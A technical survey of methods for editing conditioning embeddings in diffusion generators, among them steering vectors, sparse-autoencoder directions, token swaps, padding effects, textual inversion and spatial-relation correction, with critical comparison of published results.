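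No edit strength helps if the generator cannot draw one end of the scale. Ekin and Gandelsman prompted the unedited model for a hand with five fingers and a hand with six, and it drew five both times. The encoder presumably gives the two prompts different embeddings, but moving from one to the other has no effect on the number of fingers. *SAEdit* shows a milder version of this problem, in which making a dog green also made it look like a cartoon, perhaps because most green dogs in the generator's training data were cartoons.

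### Other ways to find a direction

The difference of means relies entirely on the text encoder. An earlier method for CLIP-based generators starts in a similar way, with the difference between the embeddings of "person" in "an old person" and "a young person". Because of CLIP's causal mask, this works only for words that come before the noun. The method can then correct the direction with the generator's own noise predictions. It generates a picture of a person, adds noise, and has the generator predict the clean picture three times, with a neutral prompt ($\hat x_0$), with "old" ($\hat x_+$) and with "young" ($\hat x_-$). This gives a target for every edit strength:

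$$\hat x_{\text{target}}(\alpha)=\hat x_0+\alpha\,(\hat x_+-\hat x_-)$$

With the weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts the vector $v$ until adding $\alpha v$ to the embedding of "person" makes the generator predict this target. The corrected vector reflects both how the encoder represents the words and how the generator uses them, and it has fewer side effects. For example, the uncorrected direction for a vehicle's price sometimes turned the car around.

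Kamenetsky and colleagues look for cleaner directions with a sparse autoencoder. This network converts each T5 token embedding from 4,096 numbers to 65,536, of which only about 300 are active, and then reconstructs the embedding from them. Each active number is meant to stand for a single recognisable feature. They trained the network on 12 million prompts, or about 800 million tokens.

To find the entries for laughing, they encode "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and take the highest value of each entry over all tokens in a prompt. They divide the second list by the first and keep only the entries with the largest ratios. If three entries go from $(5,\,0.1,\,2)$ to $(5,\,4,\,2.2)$, the ratios are 1, 40 and 1.1, and only the second entry survives. They repeat this for 100 pairs and use singular value decomposition to extract the main direction $d_{\text{edit}}$ that the results share. The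 edited token embedding is

$$e'=S_{\text{dec}}\big(S_{\text{enc}}(e)+\omega\,d_{\text{edit}}\big)$$

where $S_{\text{enc}}$ and $S_{\text{dec}}$ are the two halves of the autoencoder and $\omega$ is the edit strength.

This works much like an ordinary steering vector. The decoder of a sparse autoencoder is usually linear, so the formula adds a fixed vector to the reconstructed embedding. The autoencoder helps choose that vector, but it also introduces a small error because the reconstruction is not exact even at $\omega=0$. A single prompt pair gave a weak "angry" edit, and 100 pairs gave a strong one that also altered the woman's hair colour and necklace. These details returned to normal when the strength started near zero and grew exponentially over the denoising steps, so a good part of the edit's precision came from timing.

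In *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (August 2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to a different type of generator, Infinity. Infinity is autoregressive, meaning it predicts a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. It begins with a 1 × 1 grid and adds finer detail over 13 scales, up to 64 × 64. Text tokens enter through cross-attention.

Their method, ATA, learns a direction from one reference picture, for example of a fat cat. A small attention network produces two vectors. One makes the generator reproduce the picture from the prompt "a cat", the other from "a fat cat". Ideally, each leads from the average picture for its prompt ($\mu$) to the reference picture ($\phi$), so that

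$$d_{\text{fat}}=(\phi-\mu_{\text{cat}})-(\phi-\mu_{\text{fat cat}})=\mu_{\text{fat cat}}-\mu_{\text{cat}}$$

The individual cat's features cancel out, which leaves another difference of means, this time learned through the generator. The researchers even used the vector to make a chair look fat. They also compared the learned directions with the plain difference between text tokens. When a vision-language model was used to score the results, the learned directions scored about 6% higher on the intended change, 3% higher on leaving other attributes alone and 2% higher on picture quality. These gains are fairly small for a method that needs a reference picture and 500 optimisation steps.

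The right token to edit also depends on the method. ATA adds "fat" to the "A" in "A cat", because adding it to "cat" changed which cat appeared. Ekin and Gandelsman's rules would choose "cat" instead. ATA produced artefacts at high strengths and worked poorly for colour.

*AttriCtrl* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed direction with a small trained network, the value encoder, which turns a number between 0 and 1 into 32 extra token embeddings. These are fed to a frozen FLUX model along with the prompt's embeddings. Because the network is nonlinear, its output can follow a curve as the number rises. Brightness, detail, realism and safety each have their own value encoder. Brightness is the average pixel brightness, detail is the entropy of the grey levels, and realism is how much closer CLIP places a picture to a description of a photograph than to one of a cartoon. The scale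 is relative, so a brightness of 0.7 means brighter than about 70% of the training pictures.

Ten people compared series of pictures in which an attribute increased, and they found AttriCtrl's progression the most natural in 86% of cases. AttriCtrl was much less good at matching requested values. The average gap between the requested and the measured value was 0.21 for brightness, 0.25 for realism, 0.30 for safety and 0.36 for detail. If the requests were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a generator that always produced 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average. AttriCtrl did better than writing the number into the prompt, which gave errors of 0.27 to 0.41, but only its brightness control clearly beats always producing 0.5. It can apparently make a picture more or less detailed without matching a requested level.

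### Edit success and smoothness

A slider needs to be smooth as well as effective. Ekin and Gandelsman propose a measure called Monotonic Increment Deviation (MID), which compares how much the attribute changes at each step with how much the whole picture changes. They generate six pictures at evenly spaced strengths. For each step from one picture to the next, they record the absolute change in the attribute score and the LPIPS distance. Dividing by the totals gives each step's share of the semantic change, $p_i$, and of the perceptual change, $q_i$. Then

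$$\text{MID}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

Zero is the best value. Suppose a slider has three steps with semantic shares of $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$, so most of the smile appears in the first step, while the picture as a whole changes evenly, with a share of one third per step. The absolute differences between the two sets of shares are 0.267, 0.033 and 0.233, and half their sum is about 0.27.

MID fails to detect two problems. If the smile and the picture both change completely in the first step and then stop changing, the shares are $(1,0,0)$ for both and MID is zero, even though the slider works like an on-off switch. A smile that grows, shrinks and grows again can also score zero because the formula uses absolute changes, so MID does not test whether the change is monotonic, although its name includes that word.

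The table gives the main comparison, on 198 prompts.

| Method | What it changes | Edit success | MID | DreamSim distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering vector on FLUX.dev | conditioning embedding | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Steering vector on Qwen-Image-Edit | conditioning embedding | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| SAEdit | conditioning embedding | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| FluxSpace | inner activations | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
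| Flux Slider | weights | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | inner modulation, through a trained module | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| SliderEdit | weights | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

On FLUX.dev, the steering vector matches Flux Slider, which needs training for each attribute, and clearly beats FluxSpace, the other training-free method. FluxSpace has the best MID in the table but the lowest edit success, so a good MID alone is weak evidence that a method edits well.

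The rise from 0.38 to 0.63 is weak evidence for Ekin and Gandelsman's claim that simple steering works better as generators improve, because the two numbers measure different things. The 0.63 comes from a test on Qwen-Image-Edit, which changes an existing picture according to a written instruction. The model first carried out the full edit, and the method then subtracted the steering vector to undo it by degrees. The score therefore mostly measures how well Qwen-Image-Edit follows instructions, though the test does show that a vector can tone down a finished edit fairly smoothly. The 0.38 is also uncertain, because the paper's scores by type of edit (0.34 for styles, 0.60 for scene-wide changes and 0.43 for local ones) average 0.46. For every other method in the table, the overall score is within 0.02 of the corresponding average.

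SliderEdit, the most effective method, also starts from a finished edit. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) explains that SliderEdit adds a small trained matrix to the weights of each layer. At full strength, this matrix suppresses the instruction. Training covers only the two ends of the slider, so nothing forces the positions in between to change evenly. Zarei and colleagues tested existing sliders on 57 kinds of edit and found many sudden jumps, for example in hair colour. Their measures avoid MID's blind spots. Vision-language models judge which of two neighbouring pictures shows the stronger edit, and a separate score is lower when the distances between neighbours are uneven or the slider hardly changes anything. When they also trained the intermediate positions, the overall score was 18.5% higher than that of the best earlier method.

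SAEdit scored low in Ekin and Gandelsman's tests, but in its own paper people preferred it overall to four alternatives, in 70% to 93% of comparisons. The results differ mostly because Kamenetsky and colleagues tested edits to people, such as smiles and beards, while Ekin and Gandelsman included styles and whole scenes. In the latter tests, SAEdit scored 0.32 on local edits and only 0.06 on styles. Ekin and Gandelsman also had to build SAEdit's directions themselves for most attributes, because its developers had published no clear instructions for doing so.

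For smiling and anime style, the two methods' vectors are almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.03 and −0.01. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers would typically have a similarity of around ±0.02. Ekin and Gandelsman conclude that several unrelated directions can produce the same attribute. This is plausible for smiling, which both methods can produce, but SAEdit's results for anime style are poor, so its vector may not represent that style at all.

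Even with evenly spaced steps, moving along a straight line can skip the intermediate stages of an attribute. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted FLUX models for five grades of an attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and recorded the activations inside the generator. The middle grades lay well off the straight line between the ends. Adding a growing multiple of one fixed vector to the activations left the hair unchanged for a while and then switched it abruptly. Following a curve fitted through all five grades changed the pictures more gradually. It also raised agreement with the intended change from 0.108 to 0.170 on a CLIP-based measure and lowered FID from 47.9 to 28.6.

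These results concern activations and do not carry over directly to embedding edits. Because a generator is nonlinear, a straight path through the embeddings can become a curved path inside it, possibly even the right one. This is not guaranteed, and the range search cannot correct a bad path because it only changes the spacing of points along the line.

### Other places to intervene

The most systematic comparison of places to intervene is in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts nine attributes of music generated by Ace-Step, including tempo, mood and the presence of a piano. It varies the strength of each method and plots how much the attribute changes against how much of the original piece remains. A larger area under this curve means the method is more effective.

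| Place of intervention | Method | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning embedding, whole prompt | Text Embeddings | 0.014 |
| Conditioning embedding, subject tokens | Token Embeddings | 0.035 |
| New prompt from a chosen step onwards | PCI | 0.084 |
| The generator's prediction at each step | FreeSliders | 0.079 |
| Weights | Concept Sliders | 0.086 |
| Activations in all layers | mean difference | 0.075 |
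| Activations in two layers | mean difference | 0.104 |
| Activations in two layers | sparse autoencoder | 0.118 |

Adding a vector to the whole conditioning embedding scored lowest of the methods compared. Adding it only to the subject's tokens, as Ekin and Gandelsman do for images, more than doubled the score but still scored far below the other methods. The 32 raters also ranked adding a vector to the whole embedding near the bottom.

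Two of Ace-Step's 24 cross-attention layers control most of the musical attributes. When Staniszewski and colleagues let the edited subject tokens reach only those two layers, effectiveness fell by 8%, so disturbance from changes in the other 22 does not explain why embedding edits are weak. Such disturbance is consistent with the results for activations, where steering only the two important layers raised effectiveness from 0.075 to 0.104.

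PCI, in the third row of the table, starts with the original prompt and at a chosen step switches to one that names the attribute, so it replaces one conditioning embedding with another during generation. It did about as well as the methods that change the weights or the prediction. The embedding can evidently carry the information, and the difficulty seems to lie in adding a fixed vector. However, PCI's changes were about three times as uneven as those of Concept Sliders on one measure and five times as uneven on another.

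It is unclear how far this ranking applies to pictures. The main comparison used a single music generator, and Staniszewski and colleagues note that the important layers in image generators tend to vary with the kind of concept. They also set each method's maximum strength by the total change it caused, rather than searching for it separately for each prompt.

For pictures, an alternative is to leave the embeddings as they are and scale their effect. Endo, Hao and Sumi (2026), in *FlowSlider*, do this for existing photographs. At each step, the generator predicts a velocity for the current picture under a source prompt such as "autumn" and another under a target prompt such as "winter". The difference between the two is the steering term. A separate fidelity term keeps the result close to the photograph:

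$$V_s=V_{\text{fidelity}}+s\,V_{\text{steer}}$$

Only the steering term grows with the strength $s$. When Endo and colleagues doubled both terms, the pictures showed ringing and looked too sharp. They also found that the two terms are nearly perpendicular, which helps explain why one can grow without disrupting the other. The method needs several predictions per step, whereas a steering vector adds none. The same vector also works in other generators that use the same text encoder, including some video generators.

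## Adding, replacing and teaching content through tokens

An attribute edit changes how something looks, such as how broadly a man smiles. Steering vectors suit these edits because attributes come in degrees. A content edit changes which things appear, such as replacing a cat with a dog, adding sunglasses to a face, or showing one particular mug that no ordinary word describes. Most methods for editing content exchange whole token embeddings or create a new input word vector.

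### Swapping one token embedding

Suppose a user likes a generated picture of a dog and wants the same picture with a cat. Changing the prompt from "a photo of a dog" to "a photo of a cat" often rearranges the whole scene, even from the same starting noise. Yu and colleagues instead encode both prompts and combine the results. If $e^s$ is the embedding of the source prompt and $e^t$ that of the target prompt, the generator receives

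$$e_i^*=\begin{cases}e_i^t & \text{if the prompts differ at position } i\\ e_i^s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the paper's examples from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the cat takes the dog's place and the layout and background stay largely the same. This is probably because the swap changes only one of the 77 embedding rows. Rewriting the prompt changes 72, the row for "dog" and every row after it, because CLIP's causal mask lets each token affect the embeddings of later ones. The swap also works for verbs, for example to make a walking girl run or dance.

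Mixing the two embeddings, $w\,e_{\text{dog}}+(1-w)\,e_{\text{cat}}$, gives animals between a dog and a cat. To check that the noun is the right place to intervene, Yu's group also optimised a separate mixing weight for each of the 77 positions, to get a picture that matched the new text but stayed close to the old picture. The resulting weights closely resembled the simple swap. However, the researchers also recommend starting this optimisation from the swap, which may partly explain the agreement. They report no success rates.

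The rest of the picture can still change after a swap, because the noun's new key changes the attention weights of all the other tokens. Suppose only two tokens matter to a position in the background, the noun with a score of 1 and "sofa" with a score of 2. The softmax gives "sofa" 73% of the weight. If the new noun scores 2, that share falls to 50%. The next denoising step then starts from a slightly different picture, and the difference can grow over later steps.

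An existing photograph has no starting noise to reuse, so an editor first has to compute noise that approximately reproduces it. *Prompt Tuning Inversion for Text-driven Image Editing Using Diffusion Models* (Dong, 2023) instead stores the photograph's details in the conditioning embedding, which it optimises until the embedding reproduces the photograph. It then interpolates between this embedding and the target prompt's.

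### Traces of the old noun

Suppose an edit to the prompt "a cat on a sofa" replaces only the embedding of "cat" with that of "dog" from "a dog on a sofa". The new row is exactly right because the encoder computes it using only the start marker, "a" and "dog", but the 74 rows after it are still wrong because the encoder computed them using "cat".

A toy encoder shows how much this can leave behind. Its input vectors are $(1,0)$ for "cat", $(0,1)$ for "dog" and $(0,0)$ for everything else. To produce each output row, the encoder takes the input vector at that position and adds the average of all input vectors up to and including it. The first number in a row then measures how much "cat" the row contains, and the second how much "dog".

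| Token | Original prompt | After the swap | "a dog on a sofa" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| noun | (1.33, 0) | (0, 1.33) | (0, 1.33) |
| on | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0) | (0, 0.25) |
| a | (0.20, 0) | (0.20, 0) | (0, 0.20) |
| sofa | (0.17, 0) | (0.17, 0) | (0, 0.17) |
| end marker | (0.14, 0) | (0.14, 0) | (0, 0.14) |
| 70 padding tokens, summed | (2.33, 0) | (2.33, 0) | (0, 2.33) |

After the swap, one row of the table holds 1.33 of "dog", and the other rows hold small amounts of "cat" that total 3.09. A real encoder weights tokens unevenly and has many layers, so its proportions will differ, but the swap still leaves the later rows unchanged.

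Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, measured how visible such traces are in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 400 prompts such as "a cat and a dog", with animals from a list of 17, and checked the pictures with an object detector that agreed with people's labels for 81% of them. Without any edit, both animals appeared, separate and unblended, in only 12.25% of pictures. The first appeared alone in 46% and the second alone in 20%. Swapping the names reversed the bias, which fits the causal mask, since the mask lets the first noun leave traces in the second but not the other way round.

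When Chen and colleagues then masked the embeddings of all the words, only 4% of pictures contained neither animal, so the markers and padding carry enough information to draw a cat or a dog. When they masked only "a cat and", the dog appeared alone in 82% of pictures. The cat still appeared in about 15%, either alone, beside the dog or blended with it. So a noun that keeps its own embedding usually has more influence than one that leaves only traces in other embeddings. This suggests that the sofa example would give a dog in most pictures and sometimes a dog with feline features. The results are only a rough guide because the group masked the noun instead of replacing it, and the remaining noun's embedding contained traces of the masked one.

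They also tried giving the second noun a clean embedding, taken from "a photo of a dog". The dog appeared alone in 30.25% of pictures, up from 20%, but both animals appeared in only 7%, down from 12.25%. A clean embedding can therefore strengthen one object without making both more likely to appear together. Their method, TEBOpt, adjusts the embeddings more gently, moving each noun's embedding towards its clean version and away from the other tokens.

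### Why padding matters in some models

The padding can matter a great deal in Stable Diffusion 1.4 because the model pads prompts with copies of the end marker. CLIP's training directly optimises only the end marker's position to summarise the text. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, studied 458 prompts that make the model reproduce a training image. They set different rows to zero and compared the results with the unedited picture, using a copy-detection score that gives an exact copy 1.

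| Rows set to zero | Similarity to the unedited picture |
| --- | --- |
| End marker | 0.95 |
| All words | 0.42 |
| All padding | 0.07 |
| End marker and all padding | 0.04 |

For these memorised prompts, swapping a noun after encoding would probably change little, but they are an extreme case. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, zeroing 70% of the padding lowered the CLIP score only from 0.35 to 0.34. On the memorised prompts, the same edit cut similarity to 0.10, so it can stop the model from copying its training pictures with little effect on the CLIP score for ordinary prompts.

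*Padding Tone* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion for Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, where replacing a prompt's padding embeddings with those from an empty prompt barely changed the pictures. This is compatible with Kim and No's result, although they present the two as contradictory. They note that Stable Diffusion 2.1 no longer pads with end markers. They also replaced embeddings with zeros, which are unlike anything the encoder produces, while *Padding Tone* used ordinary padding. The difference in padding also helps explain why Yu's and Yang's groups disagreed about the role of padding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL.

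### Leakage in newer encoders

The word "cat" seems to leave fewer traces in the embeddings of other words in FLUX than in Stable Diffusion 1.4, although FLUX's main encoder, T5, has no causal mask and could spread them to words on both sides. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) kept the embeddings of one word or phrase, replaced all others with clean padding and generated a picture from the result. A vision-language model then checked whether anything else from the prompt had appeared. Among 15,950 pairs of words or phrases, one carried visible information about the other in 10.65% of cases, about equally often in each direction. In "a green dog", the embedding of "dog" produced no green. A noun swap should therefore be cleaner in FLUX, although FLUX also receives a pooled embedding, which would still describe a cat.

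When leakage does occur, it can change what a word means. Given "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", FLUX drew a zebra crossing. Kaplan's group collected 110 prompts whose intended meaning was clear but which the generator had misread. They encoded the misread phrase, here "standing zebra", on its own and put its clean embeddings back into the full prompt. This reduced the error rate from 79% to 20% on FLUX-dev and from 94% to 14% on FLUX-schnell. RAG-Diffusion, which confines each object to a box, reduced the rates only to 39% and 43%. The starting rates are high because the group selected prompts that had failed.

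An editor also has to find the right token. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican by itself. For 89% of the words and phrases tested, at least one token was enough to produce the concept by itself, but in those with several tokens, 52% of the tokens were not. Removing these insufficient tokens lowered the share of pictures that failed to match their prompts from 16.5% to 13%. Replacing the wrong part of a long name may therefore have no effect. In CLIP and Gemma, a Google language model that encodes prompts for the SANA generator, the useful token is always the last one, but CLIP keeps most of the meaning in its end marker.

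### Confining a swap to a region

In SDXL, Yang and colleagues found that swapping a noun worked well for prompts with one object but often failed in scenes with several. The end marker still describes the old object, and on its own it was enough to generate the prompt's content. Their method, Prompt-Softbox-Prompt (PSP), therefore uses the swapped embeddings over most of the picture but only the target prompt where the old object stands:

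1. In each cross-attention layer, it keeps the source prompt's keys and replaces the old noun's value with the new one's. The source prompt thus still decides where the noun acts.
2. The user draws a rectangle around the object. Within it, the method marks the positions that give the old noun the most weight, which produces a mask $M$ with 1 for the object and 0 elsewhere.
3. It combines two attention results, with $s$ for source and $t$ for target:

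$$\text{Attn}=(1-M)\,\text{Attn}(Q,K_s,\text{Swap}(V_s,V_t))+M\,\text{Attn}(Q,K_t,V_t)$$

Inside the mask, the source prompt's end marker can no longer bring back the old object through cross-attention. The method applies the edit only between two chosen denoising steps, because starting too early changes the layout and starting too late lets the old object take shape first. PSP does more than edit embeddings, since it gives different parts of the picture different conditioning within the same layer.

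The 2024 preprint shows convincing examples, such as a horse that becomes a fox. The method also turned a picture of someone riding a horse into one of someone riding a tiger, a scene that SDXL had difficulty generating from a prompt. Some edits had side effects. Replacing one famous athlete with another changed the number on the shirt, and objects close to the rectangle sometimes changed slightly. The preprint compares the method with three other editors only through example pictures, so it is hard to tell how often the method succeeds. The user must choose the rectangle and the steps for each picture.

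Adding an object is harder than replacing one because there is no old token to swap out. Yang's group first put the new phrase into the padding positions, but the object often failed to appear because nothing in the image features matched its keys. The method worked better when they also drew a box in which the generator received only the new phrase. They used this to add sunglasses that fitted the face.

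*ASemConsist* (2025) also writes content into the padding, in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. It takes the part of each padding embedding that lies in the span of the wanted description and mixes it with the original:

$$e_{\text{pad}}\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{pad}}+\gamma\,e_{\text{pad}}P$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto that span and $\gamma$ sets the strength. For $e_{\text{pad}}=(3,4)$, a wanted direction $(1,0)$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the result is $(3,2)$, so the wanted part stays the same and the rest shrinks. A second step subtracts the part that matches an unwanted description. The method can only emphasise what the padding already contains. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the padding from two of the three encoders held little information about the prompt, which may be why the method uses only the third encoder's padding.

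### Singular vectors

Yu's group also looked for useful directions within the embedding of a single prompt. Singular value decomposition writes this 77 × 768 table as $e=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, a sum of simple patterns in order of strength. Pattern $k$ has a left vector $u_k$ with one number per token, a right vector $v_k$ with one number per column, and a strength $\sigma_k$. They tested two kinds of edit:

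$$e'=e+\mathcal{P}(e\,v_k)\qquad\text{or}\qquad e'=e+\mathcal{P}(u_k^{\top}e)$$

The first product is a single column and the second a single row, and $\mathcal{P}$ copies either one to fill the table. With the prompt "a photo of car" and the same noise, the first right singular vector gave cars that ranged from outdated to sporty. Yu and colleagues report that almost every singular vector had a recognisable meaning, but someone has to look at the pictures to identify it.

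The algebra makes their interpretation doubtful. Since $u_k^{\top}e=\sigma_k v_k^{\top}$, the second edit adds the same vector to every token, like an ordinary steering vector applied to the whole prompt. In the first edit, $e\,v_k=\sigma_k u_k$, so each token gets one number copied into all 768 columns. All right vectors therefore move tokens along the same line and differ only in how far they move each token. For example, with two tokens $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the first right vector is $(1,0)$, but the edit moves the first token by $(3,3)$ and leaves the second unchanged. The edit may well make the car sportier, but that does not show that $v_k$ represents sportiness.

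### Learned tokens

Sometimes no word describes the wanted content well enough. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, addressed this with textual inversion, which learns a new input word vector from three to five example pictures. The vector belongs to a placeholder word $S_*$ and starts as a copy of a rough description, such as "cat". The method puts the placeholder into neutral sentences such as "A photo of $S_*$" and adjusts the vector to reduce the generator's usual noise-prediction error on the example pictures:

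$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\theta(y_v))\big\|^2$$

Here $y_v$ is the sentence with the vector $v$ in place of $S_*$, $c_\theta$ is the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator. Training updates only $v$, for 5,000 steps in the original tests, and keeps both networks frozen. The same objective can capture a pose or a viewpoint. It can also recover a concept that developers tried to erase, if the generator can still produce it.

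A learned token enters before the encoder, so the encoder spreads its meaning to later tokens, as it does with any other word. In "$S_*$ on a sofa", where $S_*$ stands for a particular animal, the embeddings of the end marker and padding also reflect that animal. Swapping only the animal's embedding after the encoder would leave them unchanged.

The learned vector can hold details, such as the pattern on a teapot, that human descriptions of up to 30 words failed to convey. But the training objective rewards only reconstructing the examples, not following the rest of a prompt. A prompt for a painting of a particular dog in a Santa hat, for example, may produce the right dog without the hat. Gal and colleagues noted this trade-off between fidelity and editability.

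*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to the length of the vector. Ordinary input word vectors in CLIP have a length of about 0.4, while learned ones often exceed 20. The encoder adds a position vector to each input word vector and then normalises the sum. If the position vector is $(0,0.1)$, a word vector $(0.4,0)$ gives $(0.97,0.24)$ after normalisation, but $(20,0)$ gives $(1.00,0.005)$, which contains almost no information about position. Each layer also adds an update of limited size, which barely changes the direction of such a long vector. In the experiments, a layer turned tokens learned in the ordinary way by 21° on average, compared with 34° for tokens of normal length. An overlong token therefore picks up little information from the words around it.

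DTI fixes the embedding's length at the vocabulary's average and learns only its direction, with a slight pull towards an ordinary word such as "dog". The table shows similarity to the example pictures and agreement with the prompt for SDXL and the larger version of SANA 1.5. Higher is better for both measures.

| Method | SDXL: subject | SDXL: prompt | SANA: subject | SANA: prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
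| Textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 | 0.446 | 0.646 |
| The same, shortened after training | 0.243 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.548 |
| CrossInit | 0.545 | 0.464 | 0.299 | 0.622 |
| DTI | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.452 | 0.757 |

DTI follows prompts best on both generators. Kim and colleagues say that it also maintains similarity to the subject, which is true for SANA but not for SDXL, where the similarity score fell from 0.561 to 0.450. Shortening the vector after training helped on SDXL but made prompt-following worse on the larger SANA, so excess length cannot be the only problem there. Learning at a fixed length also allows smooth interpolation between two learned tokens, for example from a dog to a teapot.

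DTI needs about seven minutes of training per subject on SDXL. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) replaces this optimisation with a small network that predicts the learned token from CLIP features. This takes 2 seconds, compared with 2,400 for the original textual inversion. However, the method fine-tunes the generator beforehand, so it lacks one of the main advantages of textual inversion, that it works with an unmodified model.

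## Controlling layout through embeddings

The evidence that embedding edits alone can control layout is weak. Position, pose and viewpoint are harder to edit than attributes because a conditioning embedding describes what a picture contains but has no coordinates. One kind of edit corrects relations such as "left of" fairly often, and learned tokens can turn an object roughly towards a requested angle. More accurate methods also train the generator's weights, add trained modules or intervene during denoising. This section uses "a cup to the left of a book" as its example request.

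### Why a plain prompt misplaces objects

*Laytrol* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that in FLUX, every image token has its own position $(i,j)$, but all text tokens share the position $(0,0)$. The generator therefore has to place each object through attention. The starting noise also favours some layouts. In *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance*, Chen, Laina and Vedaldi (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for a dog and then for a cat with the same starting noise, and both animals appeared in the same place. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) uses this effect by searching for starting noise that gives the right arrangement.

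The text encoder adds to the problem. *Relation Rectification in Diffusion Model* (Wu, Yang and Wang, 2024) compared prompts that differ only in the order of the objects, like "a cup to the left of a book" and "a book to the left of a cup". The embeddings of the two end markers had a cosine similarity close to 1, so they gave the generator little information about which object goes on which side.

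Training data probably matters too. *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset* (2024) reports that only 0.72% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of web images, contain words for spatial relations. Almost two thirds of these words are "left" or "right", but images are mirrored at random during training, so these two words are useless as labels.

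Chen and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion, given plain prompts from VISOR, a benchmark of prompts with two objects and a spatial relation, drew both objects in 29.86% of pictures. It arranged them correctly in 62.98% of those, compared with about 50% for guessing between left and right. At these rates, 100 attempts at our request would give about 30 pictures with both a cup and a book, of which about 19 would have the cup on the left. Newer generators do better. In Huang and colleagues' tests, FLUX.1 scored 28.63 for spatial relations, compared with 12.46 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

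### Correcting "left of" in the embedding

Wu and colleagues' method, RRNet, changes only the end marker's embedding in Stable Diffusion 2.1:

$$e_{\text{end}}^*=e_{\text{end}}+\lambda h$$

Here $\lambda$ is the edit strength, from 0 to 1. A small network computes the correction $h$ from a graph with arrows from "cup" to "left of" and from "left of" to "book". Swapping the objects changes the graph and therefore the correction.

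To train this network, Wu and colleagues use a few example pictures for each order of the objects. If $e_y^*$ is the corrected embedding of the matching prompt and $e_{\tilde y}^*$ that of the swapped prompt, the loss is

$$10\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_y^*)\|^2-2\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_{\tilde y}^*)\|^2$$

The matching embedding should help the generator predict the noise in a picture, and the swapped one should not. The generator and the text encoder stay frozen, and training takes about 20 minutes per relation.

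Suppose the end marker is $(10,\,0.1)$ for our request and $(10,\,-0.1)$ for the swapped prompt, so their cosine similarity is 0.9998. Adding corrections of $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$ at an edit strength of 0.6 changes the embeddings to $(10,\,1.3)$ and $(10,\,-1.3)$ and lowers their similarity to 0.967. This gives the generator a clearer signal about which object belongs on the left.

Wu and colleagues chose the end marker because masking it destroyed the relation, while masking individual words changed little. In another example, they replaced the end marker in the embedding of "A corgi" with the one from "A cat inside the box", and the generator drew a corgi inside a box. Even a plain replacement can therefore sometimes transfer a layout.

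They tested RRNet on eight positional relations and had two vision-language models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, judge the pictures.

| Edit strength | Correct relation (Qwen-VL) | Correct relation (LLaVA) | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain prompt) | 0.467 | 0.542 | 83.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.564 | 0.597 | 89.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.697 | 0.684 | 100.78 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.724 | 110.01 |

This is a real improvement, but picture quality suffers as the edit gets stronger. Part of the rise in FID may be harmless, because FID compares the pictures with ordinary photographs, and a correct picture of an odd arrangement looks less like them. The judges accepted only 85% and 76% of the dataset's own pictures, so the true accuracy may be somewhat higher. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator's weights instead, the Qwen-VL score rose only to 0.473, which makes sense if the main problem is that the two prompts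 have nearly identical embeddings.

RRNet needs separate training for each relation, and it worked less well when several corrections changed the same end marker. It also could not make Stable Diffusion draw a horse riding an astronaut. Even when it succeeds, it controls only the relation between the objects, so it can put the cup to the left of the book but not at a chosen point or distance.

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, show how an embedding without coordinates can influence position at all. They trained small generators from scratch on pictures of two coloured shapes. With T5 as the encoder, the generator read the relation mostly from the embedding of the second shape, and masking the relation words themselves had little effect. This embedding was roughly a sum of vectors for the two shapes, the second shape's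 colour and the relation. Replacing the relation vector moved the shapes:

$$e'=e-v_{\text{lower left}}+3\,v_{\text{lower right}}$$

The edit works because some attention heads compare the relation vector with the position of each image token. Suppose an image token's query contains its horizontal coordinate, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. If the relation vector in "book" adds 2 to the matching number in the word's key, the attention score rises by 2 at the far right, stays the same in the middle and falls by 2 at the far left. The book then tends to appear on the right, which leaves the left side for the cup.

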